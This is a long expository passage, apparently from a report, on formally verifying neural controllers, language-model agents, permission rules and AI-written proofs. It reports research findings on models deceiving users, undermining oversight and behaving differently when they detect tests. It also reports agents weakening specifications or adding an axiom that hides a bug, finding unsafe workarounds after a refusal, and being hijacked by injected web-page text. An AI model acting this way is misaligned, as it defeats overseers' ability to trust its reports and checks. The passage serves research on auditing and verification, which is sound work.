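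Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer developed this idea for continuous motion in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a controller condition already proved safe in the logic of KeYmaera X and derives a property for the network to satisfy. They proved that satisfying this property guarantees safety for unlimited time. A second tool, Mosaic, breaks the nonlinear constraints into linear ones without losing completeness. For networks that give vertical collision-avoidance advice, they proved safety for all time in some scenarios and mapped the regions where the advice fails in others, neither of which the ten ACAS Xu properties could have shown.

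Other researchers have divided the problem in similar ways. The systematic review *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, February 2026) describes a 2024 method by Zhou and Tripakis that splits the proof of an invariant between a network solver, which handles the part about the network, and an SMT solver, which handles the part about the environment. In a 2021 study, Genin and colleagues divided the critical encounters of a vertical collision-avoidance controller into small cubes, computed a safe range of accelerations for each, and used a solver to check whether the network always stays within that range. The result is a map of proved and unproved cubes.

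If a network doesn't meet the condition, engineers can enforce it while the system runs. Hunt and colleagues (2021) proved in differential dynamic logic which actions are safe, then replaced each unsafe action of a learning agent with a randomly chosen safe one. This works for a network of any size because nobody has to analyse the network. But their agent receives only images, so a separate, learned detector has to find the obstacles. If the detector misses one, the safeguard will allow a collision even though the theorem is true. VerSAILLE also depends on accurate detection if a camera supplies the distance.

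### What researchers use

Newcomb and Ochoa searched four publishers' libraries for studies from 2020 to mid-2025 that applied formal methods to machine learning in safety-critical systems. They selected 46 and assigned each to its main method:

| Main method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Computing the range of a network's outputs, including bound propagation | 12 |
| SMT solving and related abstraction methods | 11 |
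| Model checking | 9 |
| Monitoring at run time | 7 |
| Integer programming | 4 |
| Three other methods | 1 each |

Most of the studies use automatic solvers, with 27 of the 46 in the categories for output ranges, SMT solving and integer programming. Theorem proving has no category of its own and appears in four studies, all of which pair it with a monitor or safeguard that checks the learned component's choices while the system runs.

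The search probably missed some relevant work. Certigrad and VerSAILLE appeared at machine-learning conferences whose proceedings are outside the four libraries, and Certigrad is also too old to be included. Studies also had to report experiments, which excluded purely mathematical formalisations. Still, the overall pattern is consistent with the effort each method takes. A solver checks a property of a trained network in seconds or minutes and needs no proof from the user, whereas someone had to prove the theorems about physics by hand.

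Newcomb and Ochoa found that the studies mostly verify small or medium-sized networks, rarely test their methods in real-world conditions, and nearly always begin verification after training has finished. Only seven of the 46 explicitly discuss their own limitations. The one study of chatbots uses a monitor outside the chatbot to check whether the conversation follows a specified protocol, rather than analysing a network.

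## Language-model agents that use tools: simulated audits, protocol models and proved permission rules

The monitor in that chatbot study checks the conversation from outside. Researchers are applying the same idea to language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and calls external tools, such as a database or a payment service. For example, an agent that handles complaints for an online shop might look up orders, ask a supervisor for approval and issue refunds. The shop allows the agent to refund a customer only after a supervisor approves.

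### The model and the software around it

A thousand tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ conversations. No model checker can go through them all, and nobody has a formula that separates a fair reply from a misleading one. Tool calls are much simpler. To issue a refund, the model must produce a request in a fixed form, such as "refund, order 17, $60". The payment software can compare this request with its list of approvals without examining the conversation.

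Two papers from 2025 check language models directly, but only in restricted cases. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* covers models whose choice of action depends only on the current state of the task. If there are few enough states, a program can query the model in each one and record its choices in a table like the braking controller's. This method doesn't cover the shop's agent, whose next action depends on everything the customer has written so far. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* models text generation as a Markov chain, described in PRISM's input language. The chain branches at every token, so even with only three candidates each time, there are about 3.5 billion possible texts of 20 tokens.

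The surrounding software is easier to check because the environment model can let the language model do anything, including request any refund at any time. If the payment software still rejects every unapproved refund, the result holds for every language model, including future ones, much as the braking theorem holds for every controller behind a suitable filter. But this result doesn't show whether the agent is useful or tells customers the truth. Researchers mostly rely on simulation to assess those qualities.

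### Audits in invented scenarios

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that uses one language model to test another. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario and the behaviour to look for. For the shop, it might describe an impatient customer who wants a refund while the supervisor is at lunch. An auditor model then plays the customer and makes up the tools' outputs, so the researcher doesn't have to build a working shop. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and continue it differently. Finally, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it on 36 dimensions, such as whether the tested model deceived the user.

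Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models served as both auditor and judge, in all 25 combinations, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each tested model. The transcripts included deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and whistleblowing, in which a model reported its supposed employer to outsiders.

The team then examined whistleblowing more closely by changing one feature of the scenario at a time, much as Fremont and colleagues switched off the shadows for TaxiNet. In some versions the company was doing nothing wrong. In one, it was secretly dumping clean water into the ocean, and the documents said this was safe. Models still sometimes tried to report the company, though less often, which suggests they were partly responding to how the story was told.

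Petri is meant for exploration. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often one particular behaviour occurs. Given a description of the behaviour, a model identifies what to look for, generates scenarios, runs them with the tested model, and scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of runs that score 7 or more. The team measured four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 runs for each combination, or 19,200 runs in all.

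The team also tested the tool on models to which they had added instructions that produced known quirks. For nine of ten quirks, the tool scored the altered model clearly higher than the original. The exception was self-promotion, where the team read the transcripts and found that the original model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

### A judge instead of a formula

A judge model can score the same transcript differently the second time, whereas TaxiNet's robustness score is calculated and is always the same for the same run. In Anthropic's preliminary experiments, two scorings by the same judge typically had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85. Scores also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's own models as less misaligned than other judges did, and o4-mini tended to give scores of either 1 or 10.

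Anthropic published no figure for how well Petri's judges agree with people. Gupta and colleagues did measure agreement for Bloom, by scoring 40 transcripts by hand and comparing the results with those of 11 judge models. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two judges rank the transcripts in the same order and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.1 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The comparison also favours these two models, because the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying the two models' mistakes.

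Even a good judge can raise more false alarms than correct ones when the behaviour is rare. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a real deception, a judge that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag 90 real cases and 198 false ones. Someone has to read all 288, because counting them unread would give a deception rate nearly three times the true one.

A short program can check the refund rule without a judge by searching the log of tool calls for a refund with no earlier approval. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives an example of two runs that end in the same answer, though the agent searches and reads files first in one and looks nothing up in the other. A temporal formula checked against the log can distinguish them. Audits need a judge as well as these log checks, because a temporal formula can't establish whether the agent lied to the customer about why the refund was late.

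### When a test looks like a test

Unlike a braking controller, a language model may behave differently in a simulation if it can tell that it is in one. Anthropic found many clues in Petri's transcripts that could reveal the simulation to the model. Some messages carried dates from before the tested model's training had ended. The auditor's simulated customers used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real people do and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. In scenarios set inside AI companies whose documents discussed evaluations, models occasionally wrote that they thought they were in a test. Anthropic expects some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores, such as the one for self-preservation, to be slightly too low for this reason.

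The error could be large. Suppose a model would issue unapproved refunds in 2% of real conversations, but recognises 80% of tests as tests and follows the rule in all of those. Its measured rate would be 0.4%, or about 12 violations in 3,000 runs instead of 60. The confidence interval around that result is roughly 0.2% to 0.7%, which excludes the true rate. More runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Replacing the judge with a formula wouldn't help, because the formula would be applied to the same unrepresentative logs. A check that runs while the agent serves real customers avoids the problem, because it examines the calls the agent makes in those conversations.

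### Writing down the refund rule

In temporal logic, the rule is

¬refund W approve

W means "until, if ever", so the formula requires that no refund happens before an approval, and that none happens at all if no approval comes. This is too weak. If a supervisor approves order 17 and the agent then refunds order 18, the log satisfies it. The rule has to hold separately for every order o:

¬refund(o) W approve(o)

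*MENTOR* (2026) presents a specification language for agents that states rules in this way, once for each entity, such as an order or a customer. According to the paper, an easy mistake is to assume that naming the parameter o restricts the rule to calls about that order. The rule's author must also write a condition that compares the order number in the call with o.

The formula still allows a supervisor to approve order 17 once and the agent to refund it ten times. To rule this out, we need a second formula, in which ○ means "from the next moment on":

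□ (refund(o) → ○ (¬refund(o) W approve(o)))

The shop would have to require a fresh approval for each further refund of an order, or one approval could cover several refunds. IronFleet's specification had a similar gap, since it didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The shop would also have to compare amounts, or an approval for $20 would cover a refund of $200.

### Checking workflows and protocols

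Many developers arrange an agent's steps in a graph, in which each node is a step and each arrow leads to a possible next step. A program can check the refund rule on such a graph by deleting the node where the supervisor approves and looking for a path from the start to the refund. Any path it finds is a counterexample. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts graphs from four popular agent frameworks and checks rules like this one on them. It found that missing human approvals were common among 18 workflows. It can check a graph of 5,000 nodes in under a second. The check doesn't cover the text the model writes, and it covers only the behaviour that the graph shows. If a single node contains the model and all its tools, the graph doesn't show the order of the calls, so the program can't check it.

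Agents also need shared rules for communicating with tools and with each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, defines how an agent finds and calls tools. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined MCP and four other protocols with TLC, the model checker from the lane-change study. Their software helped them extract requirements from each protocol's documents, recording whether the text used "must", "should" or "may", and then turned the requirements into a TLA+ model.

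One of the properties they checked closely resembles the refund rule. This property, stated earlier in *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), requires the user's explicit consent before sensitive operations such as tool calls. All five protocols failed this check. Across the 11 properties and five protocols, 35 of the 55 combinations failed, 10 passed, and 10 didn't apply or went unchecked. Tests on real software confirmed 12 of the 35 failures.

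The figure of 35 overstates the problem. MCP recommends consent but doesn't require it, so the model checker's counterexample shows only that a developer can follow the protocol and still leave consent out. Zheng and colleagues count a failure as a breach only if the protocol's text uses the word "must". One such breach was that the official software kit did not clean up the output of tools before passing it on, although MCP requires servers to do so. The researchers also found a failure that did not occur in the real software, because the web connection beneath the protocol supplied what the protocol lacked.

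The passes also need careful interpretation, because TLC's search was bounded to runs of at most 12 operations, with settings such as three sessions, three tools and eight messages.

The team then combined the protocols in eight pairs and checked 43 properties of these pairs, 30 of which failed. In their main example, an agent reads a web page, opens a private file and sends a message. Each action is valid, and each server behaves correctly. But if text on the web page influences what the agent does next, the agent can send the private file to a stranger. None of the protocols makes anyone responsible for preventing this, so checking each server alone would not reveal the problem.

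### Stopping a call before it happens

A shop can also enforce its rule while the agent runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which keeps a log of an agent's tool calls and their results. When the language model proposes a call, an SMT solver checks whether the log would still satisfy the rules with that call added. If it wouldn't, the language model has to write a different call. The solver checks a single run as it unfolds, whereas model checking examines every run in advance.

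The tests of Agent-C used simulated shop and airline customers from the τ-bench benchmark. One rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its instructions but still tried to send the money to a different account when a customer insisted.

| | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 77.4% | 71.8% |
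| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 alone | 83.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 70.6% |

We should expect the 100%, because the software refuses every call that breaks a rule. The figure covers the rules as written and depends on the shop's database correctly recording how each customer paid. The right-hand column is more informative, because a guard that blocked every call would also score 100% in the left-hand column without completing any tasks.

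Other researchers got a very different result on the same benchmark. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that in one of those studies a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, the agents tended to find another unsafe way to do the task. Agent-C may do better because it checks all calls against precise rules and tells the model what was wrong, but the rules and models also differed, so this comparison can't show whether that is the reason. The evidence in general is thin, and Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty.

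They consider writing specifications the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Even a guard that works perfectly will enforce the wrong rule if the rule was mistranslated.

Blocking the last call also comes too late for some dangers. If a household robot has left a pot on the stove and gone to the front door, no single action is forbidden, but the pot may boil dry before the robot returns. To predict such dangers, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from recordings of an agent. An expert picks a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, and each combination of facts is a state. In the paper's example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned it on next in 31 of them, so the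 chain gives that step a probability of 31/184, or about 17%. While the agent works, a monitor computes the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

Wang and colleagues also deal with a weakness of the TaxiNet chain, which left out every transition its team had not observed. They add a small constant to the count of each physically possible transition. If the constant is 1 and four transitions are possible, one that never occurred in 184 observations gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5%, instead of zero.

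In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. A stricter version that halted the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. For self-driving cars, the monitor warned up to 15.8 seconds before a violation, at a threshold that produced no false alarms. The monitor's warnings are predictions from a learned model, not guarantees. The refund rule can be enforced without such predictions, because the payment software can refuse the call.

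### Proofs about a permission language

If the shop's safety depends on software that says yes or no to each request, that software had better be right. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how Amazon's developers used proof and testing on Cedar, a language for writing permission rules. Amazon built Cedar for ordinary applications and now also offers it for agents' tool calls. A Cedar request names who wants to do what to which resource, so the refund rule might look like this:

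```
permit(principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { resource has approver &&
       resource.approver in Team::"supervisors" };
```

Cedar has no memory of earlier calls, so the condition "after a supervisor approves" has become "if the order's record lists a supervisor as approver". The shop therefore needs another rule to stop the agent from filling in that field itself.

The developers wrote a simple model of Cedar in Lean, and a fast version for real use in the programming language Rust. They proved seven properties of the Lean model:

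1. If any "forbid" rule applies, Cedar denies the request.
2. If no "permit" rule applies, Cedar denies the request.
3. If Cedar allows a request, some "permit" rule applied.
4. The order of the rules, and any duplicates, make no difference.
5. When Cedar looks only at the rules relevant to a request, to save time, it reaches the same decision as with all of them.
6. If the validator accepts a rule, evaluating it never causes a type error, such as reading a field that doesn't exist.
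7. Every computation ends.

These theorems cover every possible set of rules, every request and all data. The sixth matters because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error. A misspelled field name in a "permit" rule can at worst cause a refusal, but in a "forbid" rule it could remove a prohibition without anyone noticing. The validator catches such mistakes before the rule goes into use, if the validator itself is correct. Proofs about the validator make up 82% of the 5,714 lines of proof.

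That total is about 3.4 lines of proof per line of the model, compared with about 27 per line of C for seL4. Cedar needs less proof per line partly because its proofs cover only the model. The Lean model has 1,673 lines and the Rust program has 15,693, and no theorem links the two. The developers generate millions of random rules, data sets and requests every day, run both versions on them, and compare the answers. They also test parts of the Rust program that have no Lean model, such as by converting a rule to text and back and checking that it hasn't changed.

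| Method | Faults found | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | 4 | Validator |
| Comparing Lean and Rust on random inputs | 10 | Evaluation of requests (6), validator (4) |
| Testing properties of the Rust program | 11 | Reading and formatting of rules (8), validator (3) |

Testing found 21 faults and proof found 4, but the two methods checked different things. A proof about the Lean model can't reveal a mistake in the Rust program, and nobody had modelled the part that reads rules from text. Some of the 21 faults were in the Lean model itself, and others were disagreements about what Cedar should do. For example, the Lean and Rust versions measured the length of a piece of text differently, and the developers dropped the feature because it would confuse users.

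Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine faults that random testing missed. One made the validator run forever on an input so rare that random generation had almost no chance of producing it. The developers found it because Lean won't accept a function without a proof that it terminates. Four others were in interfaces or cases that the tests didn't cover, such as schemas with errors. The quality of the random inputs mattered as much as their number. In a typical run, 35.5% of the generated conditions were just "true" or "false", which test almost nothing, and a new generator reduced this to 9.7%.

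Cedar can also translate the shop's own rules into logical formulas. An SMT solver can then automatically prove that two sets of rules allow exactly the same requests, or find a request on which they differ. An employee who tidies up the refund rules can use this to check that the new version allows the same requests as the old one.

None of this helps if the agent can reach the payment service without going through Cedar, and verified software has often failed at such boundaries. Even if every call goes through Cedar, an authorised refund can be a mistake. Suppose the agent tells the supervisor that a parcel never arrived, although the courier's record shows a delivery. The supervisor approves, the order's record names an approver, and Cedar allows the refund. The shop loses $60 even though all seven theorems hold. The shop could reduce this risk by showing supervisors the courier's record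 next to the agent's summary, so that approval doesn't depend only on what the language model wrote.

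## Proofs written by AI models

The proofs about seL4 took about 20 person-years because experts had to work them out and enter them into Isabelle. Language models can now do much of that work, and in autumn 2026 they produced proofs more than ten million lines long. Writing a proof now takes much less of people's time, but they still need a lot of time to decide what to prove and to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

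### Propose, check, retry

In the basic method, a model receives a theorem and writes a proof, and the proof assistant either accepts it or returns an error message. If it returns an error, the model reads the message and tries again. For the theorem about reversing a list twice, Isabelle would return the goal that "auto" could not prove, and the model could respond by stating and proving the missing rule. Developers can also train a model by rewarding it for each proof that the proof assistant accepts.

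The model doesn't have to be reliable. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds only 5% of the time would prove a theorem within 50 attempts with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%. The proof kernel rejects failed attempts, so they use computer time but do no other harm. Without a checker, someone would have to look for the correct proof among the 50. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and if a theorem needs an idea that the model never has, all 50 will fail.

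Baldur (First, Rabe, Ringer and Brun, 2023) was an early system in which a language model wrote whole proofs. Earlier tools mostly generated one step at a time and searched through the combinations. Baldur proved 47.9% of 6,336 Isabelle theorems. Thor, a search-based tool, proved 57%, and the two together proved 65.7%. First and colleagues also trained a model to repair failed proofs using Isabelle's error messages.

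### Programs with proofs

Baldur only had to prove theorems that were already stated. A harder task for a model is to write both a program and a proof that the program satisfies a given specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call this "vericoding" in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, of which 10,868 passed their quality checks. Dafny is a programming language with built-in contracts, and Verus adds contracts to Rust. Both pass the resulting questions to an SMT solver, so the model has to supply only the program and hints such as loop invariants. In Lean, the model has to supply the proof as well.

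Nine models had five attempts at most tasks and saw the error messages after each one:

| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | About 2,330 | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean came last because the models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics, with little code verification. They left another 4,006 Lean tasks out of the table because the tasks' specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions.

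A successful answer can be meaningless if the specification is too weak. In one task, the model must write a function that adds two numbers written as lists of 0s and 1s. The specification requires that the result contain only 0s and 1s and that its value equal the sum. Without the second requirement, a function that always returned a single 0 would pass. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful answers by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task.

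Models can also cheat. In Lean, "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. In Verus, "assume(false)" tells the verifier to assume a falsehood, from which anything follows. The benchmark's software rejected answers that used such tricks and prevented models from changing the specification.

Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 whole projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had 90 minutes per project and finished 27 of them, while Claude Opus 4.8 finished 8. The GPT-5.5 agent proved 87.3% of all the specifications. Its failures were concentrated in the other 16 projects, often because several specifications depended on the same few invariants that the agent never found. The average project has 63 specifications, so the agent would have finished almost none if its failures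 had been spread evenly.

Agents sometimes made the proof easier by changing the program. In five runs, they replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one and proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original algorithms. The new programs were correct but less efficient, which the specifications allowed.

Vero also lets an agent show that the specifications are wrong. Suppose an account's balance must be zero immediately after someone creates it, creating an existing account must change nothing, and a deposit must raise the balance by the amount paid in. A program can satisfy any one of these rules but not all three, because if someone creates an account, deposits $60 and creates the account again, the balance must be both $0 and $60. Ye and colleagues used proofs of such contradictions to correct several errors in the benchmark that human reviewers had missed. These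 proofs can't detect a specification that is consistent but too weak.

Newer models do better on proof tasks, where the program already exists. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) used 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, a collection of proof tasks from existing Lean projects. With up to eight attempts per task, Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 under the benchmark's own rules. Under a stricter count that excludes proofs relying on disallowed axioms (statements accepted without proof), it solved 89. Results also depended on the software around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 67 tasks in one version of the agent and all 100 in another.

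### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely linked to the distribution of the prime numbers. He released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files instead of a conventional proof. At ten seconds per line, one person would need about 24 working years to read them.

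Nobody has to read all of it to be confident that the theorem is true, but somebody does have to read the statement. In ordinary notation, it is roughly:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2, −4, −6 or any other negative even number, then the real part of s is ½

The negative even numbers are known zeros, so the hypothesis would be false if the statement included them. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because ζ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input.

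A small change could have made the statement worthless. Mathematicians have long known that ζ has no zeros with a real part greater than 1, so a statement covering only such zeros would be true because there are none, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. Alpöge's proof avoids this danger because the statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and not from him or Claude. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the statement the year before.

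A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

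Lean is a general-purpose programming language, and cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warned that malicious code in Lean or in a proof's source files could spoil the verification. The communities therefore ran the checkers on an export of the proof that can't execute any code.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log of his own checks, described in Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He compiled all the files without errors. The checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over 3. He confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't assume the hypothesis as an extra axiom, and that its five main theorems match the intended statements. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), he was still re-checking the full export with Lean's own kernel on 22 November.

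These checks leave little room for a logical error, but they don't explain the proof. Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all of its arguments, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers are trying to turn the code into shorter explanations. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but only after it has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

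### A library of definitions

AxiomMath, an AI company, announced another large formalisation that autumn. Its agents translated the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry and related subjects, into Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that about 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of code.

The two projects are similar in size, but the Stacks translation is much harder to audit. For the Riemann proof, people had to check five main theorems, and the central statement used definitions mathematicians had already written. In a reference work such as Stacks, other people will build on every definition and theorem. If an agent defines a geometric object too narrowly, Lean may still accept every theorem about it, because the theorems are true of the narrower object. A mathematician who relies on those theorems will then think they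 cover more than they do.

Buzzard (2025), a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, wrote in an online discussion that he had always resisted trusting AI to formalise definitions. If experts compared a random sample of 300 definitions with the original text and found no errors, the 3/N rule would put the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. At that rate, a library of 10,000 definitions could still contain up to about 100 wrong ones. So far, the claim that the translation is faithful rests mainly on the company's own account.

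### An operating system in 102 days

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about software. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system, using Claude Code agents to write the proofs in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. xv6 was not designed for verification. It runs on several processor cores and allows interrupts while the kernel is working, both of which seL4's developers had avoided or limited to keep their proof manageable.

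The main theorem describes what a user sees. If someone types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. The theorem holds for every order in which the cores can take their steps, and it also covers power failures. It is about the compiled program, so the proof doesn't assume that the compiler is correct.

The project took 102 days, including time to build the proof framework. Kaashoek and Zeldovich count 6,058 prompts, or about 60 a day, and 2,153 hours of agent time. Subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including rented computers. Two people working full-time for 102 days would work about seven person-months, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4's proofs and tools.

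That comparison is rough. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on an existing logic for concurrent programs and an official model of the processor, while the seL4 team had to develop many of its own tools. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also haven't proved that programs on xv6 keep making progress or that one program can't learn another's secrets. A system that printed nothing would satisfy their main theorem, so they ran xv6 in an emulator and saw that it prints the text.

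The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 per line of xv6's kernel, compared with 27 per line of C for seL4. It is this long partly because agents will do tedious work. Human proof engineers often use a powerful tactic that searches for the next step, but the agents wrote many of these steps out in full because Rocq checks them faster that way.

People remained heavily involved in the design, and their prompts totalled about three times the length of the paper. When the goal was vague, agents sometimes spent days adding definitions and lemmas without getting closer to a proof. For example, the agents first tried to prove that the file system survives a crash by analysing the individual bytes that each operation writes to disk. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them prove once that the disk's log applies each group of changes completely or not at all, so that the other proofs could ignore the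 details. Finding a workable design took three attempts.

The proofs were easier to maintain. Any change to the source code can move instructions and addresses throughout the compiled program and break proofs everywhere. After each change, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours, whereas people took two or three days to re-verify even a small local optimisation in seL4.

The work found ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. One kernel bug could mark an unused process slot as killed, so the next program to use the slot was killed as soon as it started.

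### What a proof costs now

Other projects report what they paid for the language models. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes formalisations of two mathematical proofs. The formalisation of a proof written by people came to 1,938 lines and cost $139, and that of a proof written by an AI model came to 2,071 lines and cost $140. A much larger project, *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), spent $20,206 between February and June 2026. Agents that wrote proofs accounted for 37% of this, at about $8 per call, and together with the agents that coordinated the work they accounted for about four-fifths.

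Human time may now be the larger expense. If an expert costs $100 an hour, one 40-hour week costs more than all the xv6 subscriptions. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* doesn't quantify the human work, but notes that reviewers focused on whether the theorems and definitions matched the original papers. The proof originally written by AI needed more feedback and more rounds of review.

The proof steps that still need people are changing quickly. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes work on cryptographic software in early 2026. The AI prover Aleph proved two theorems about the limits on a function's output, and AI provers generally handled routine case distinctions and simple arithmetic well. People still had to find loop invariants and choose the assumptions about outside components. This is a very small sample, but GPT-5.5 also got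 stuck on missing invariants in the larger Vero projects.

Metz reports in the *New York Times* that &Truth and other start-ups are building systems that could verify in hours or days what takes experts years. This is still a goal, and the companies would need to publish the specifications, costs and human hours for a real product before anyone could compare it with xv6 or seL4.

### The wrong theorem

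Near the end of the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to confirm that all the work was finished, and it replied that crash safety was not. The agents had proved a theorem about crash safety, but it assumed that after every reboot the disk contained a fresh copy of the original files. A real disk contains whatever was on it when the power failed, so the theorem did not cover recovery from a crash. The problem was noted in one line of a long design document, which neither researcher had read in full.

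Rocq correctly accepted the proof. The error was in the environment model, as when a driving model assumes that the road is always dry. Another agent, asked to verify the function that allocates entries for new files, missed a bug, changed the xv6 code and added an axiom that hid the bug. A proof kernel accepts new axioms because users sometimes need them, so a separate check has to list the axioms that each theorem depends on.

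*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) found similar problems when AI agents built verified programs for checking the answers of untrusted solvers. The agents' own tests missed defects in specifications and in the unverified code that the proofs relied on. Independent reviews found these defects and a spurious proof. No person had read the trusted parsers, which convert input files into a form the checkers can use. Almost all the agents ran on the same model, so an agent reviewing another's specification could miss the same errors.

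These faults lie in specifications, assumptions and surrounding code, where Fonseca and colleagues also found most of the bugs in systems that people had verified. The reviews caught these faults during development. There seems to be no publicly documented failure of AI-verified software in real use, but little of it has been in use for long.

More capable models don't automatically solve the specification problem. *SWE-Proof* (2026) added formal specifications to 500 real programming problems from the popular benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and to some from a second benchmark. The benchmarks' hidden tests missed about a quarter of the defects that verification caught. Agents fixed many more problems when given a correct specification, but writing their own didn't help, because their specifications omitted some of the required behaviour.

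Some precautions take little effort. Kaashoek and Zeldovich put each function's specification in a separate file from its proof, after agents had weakened specifications to make proofs easier. Members of the Lean community recommend fixed challenge files, which state a theorem using only Mathlib's definitions. A program can then confirm that a submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem. Neither precaution checks whether the original specification was right.

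Other parts of the trusted base also remain. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* still relies on Isabelle's proof kernel, several compilers and the part of Verus that reads the source code. The xv6 theorem doesn't rely on a compiler, but it does rely on the hardware model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official processor model that let one core restore a memory mapping that another had just removed. They noticed the bug because it made an invariant impossible to prove, but an error that made the proof easier could have gone unnoticed.

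### Models and simulators

AI can also reduce the work of building models and simulations. With Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, researchers can already test an agent without building a working shop. But no tool comparable to a proof kernel exists to check whether a simulated customer behaves like a real one.

The same problem affects models for model checking. A language model could write the braking controller's equations in seconds, but a model checker would accept them even if the braking rate was wrong. Retrying helps only if something can reject the wrong answer, which here requires measurements from a real car. Using a language model doesn't reduce the work of taking those measurements.

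## The proposal to give advanced AI quantitative safety guarantees

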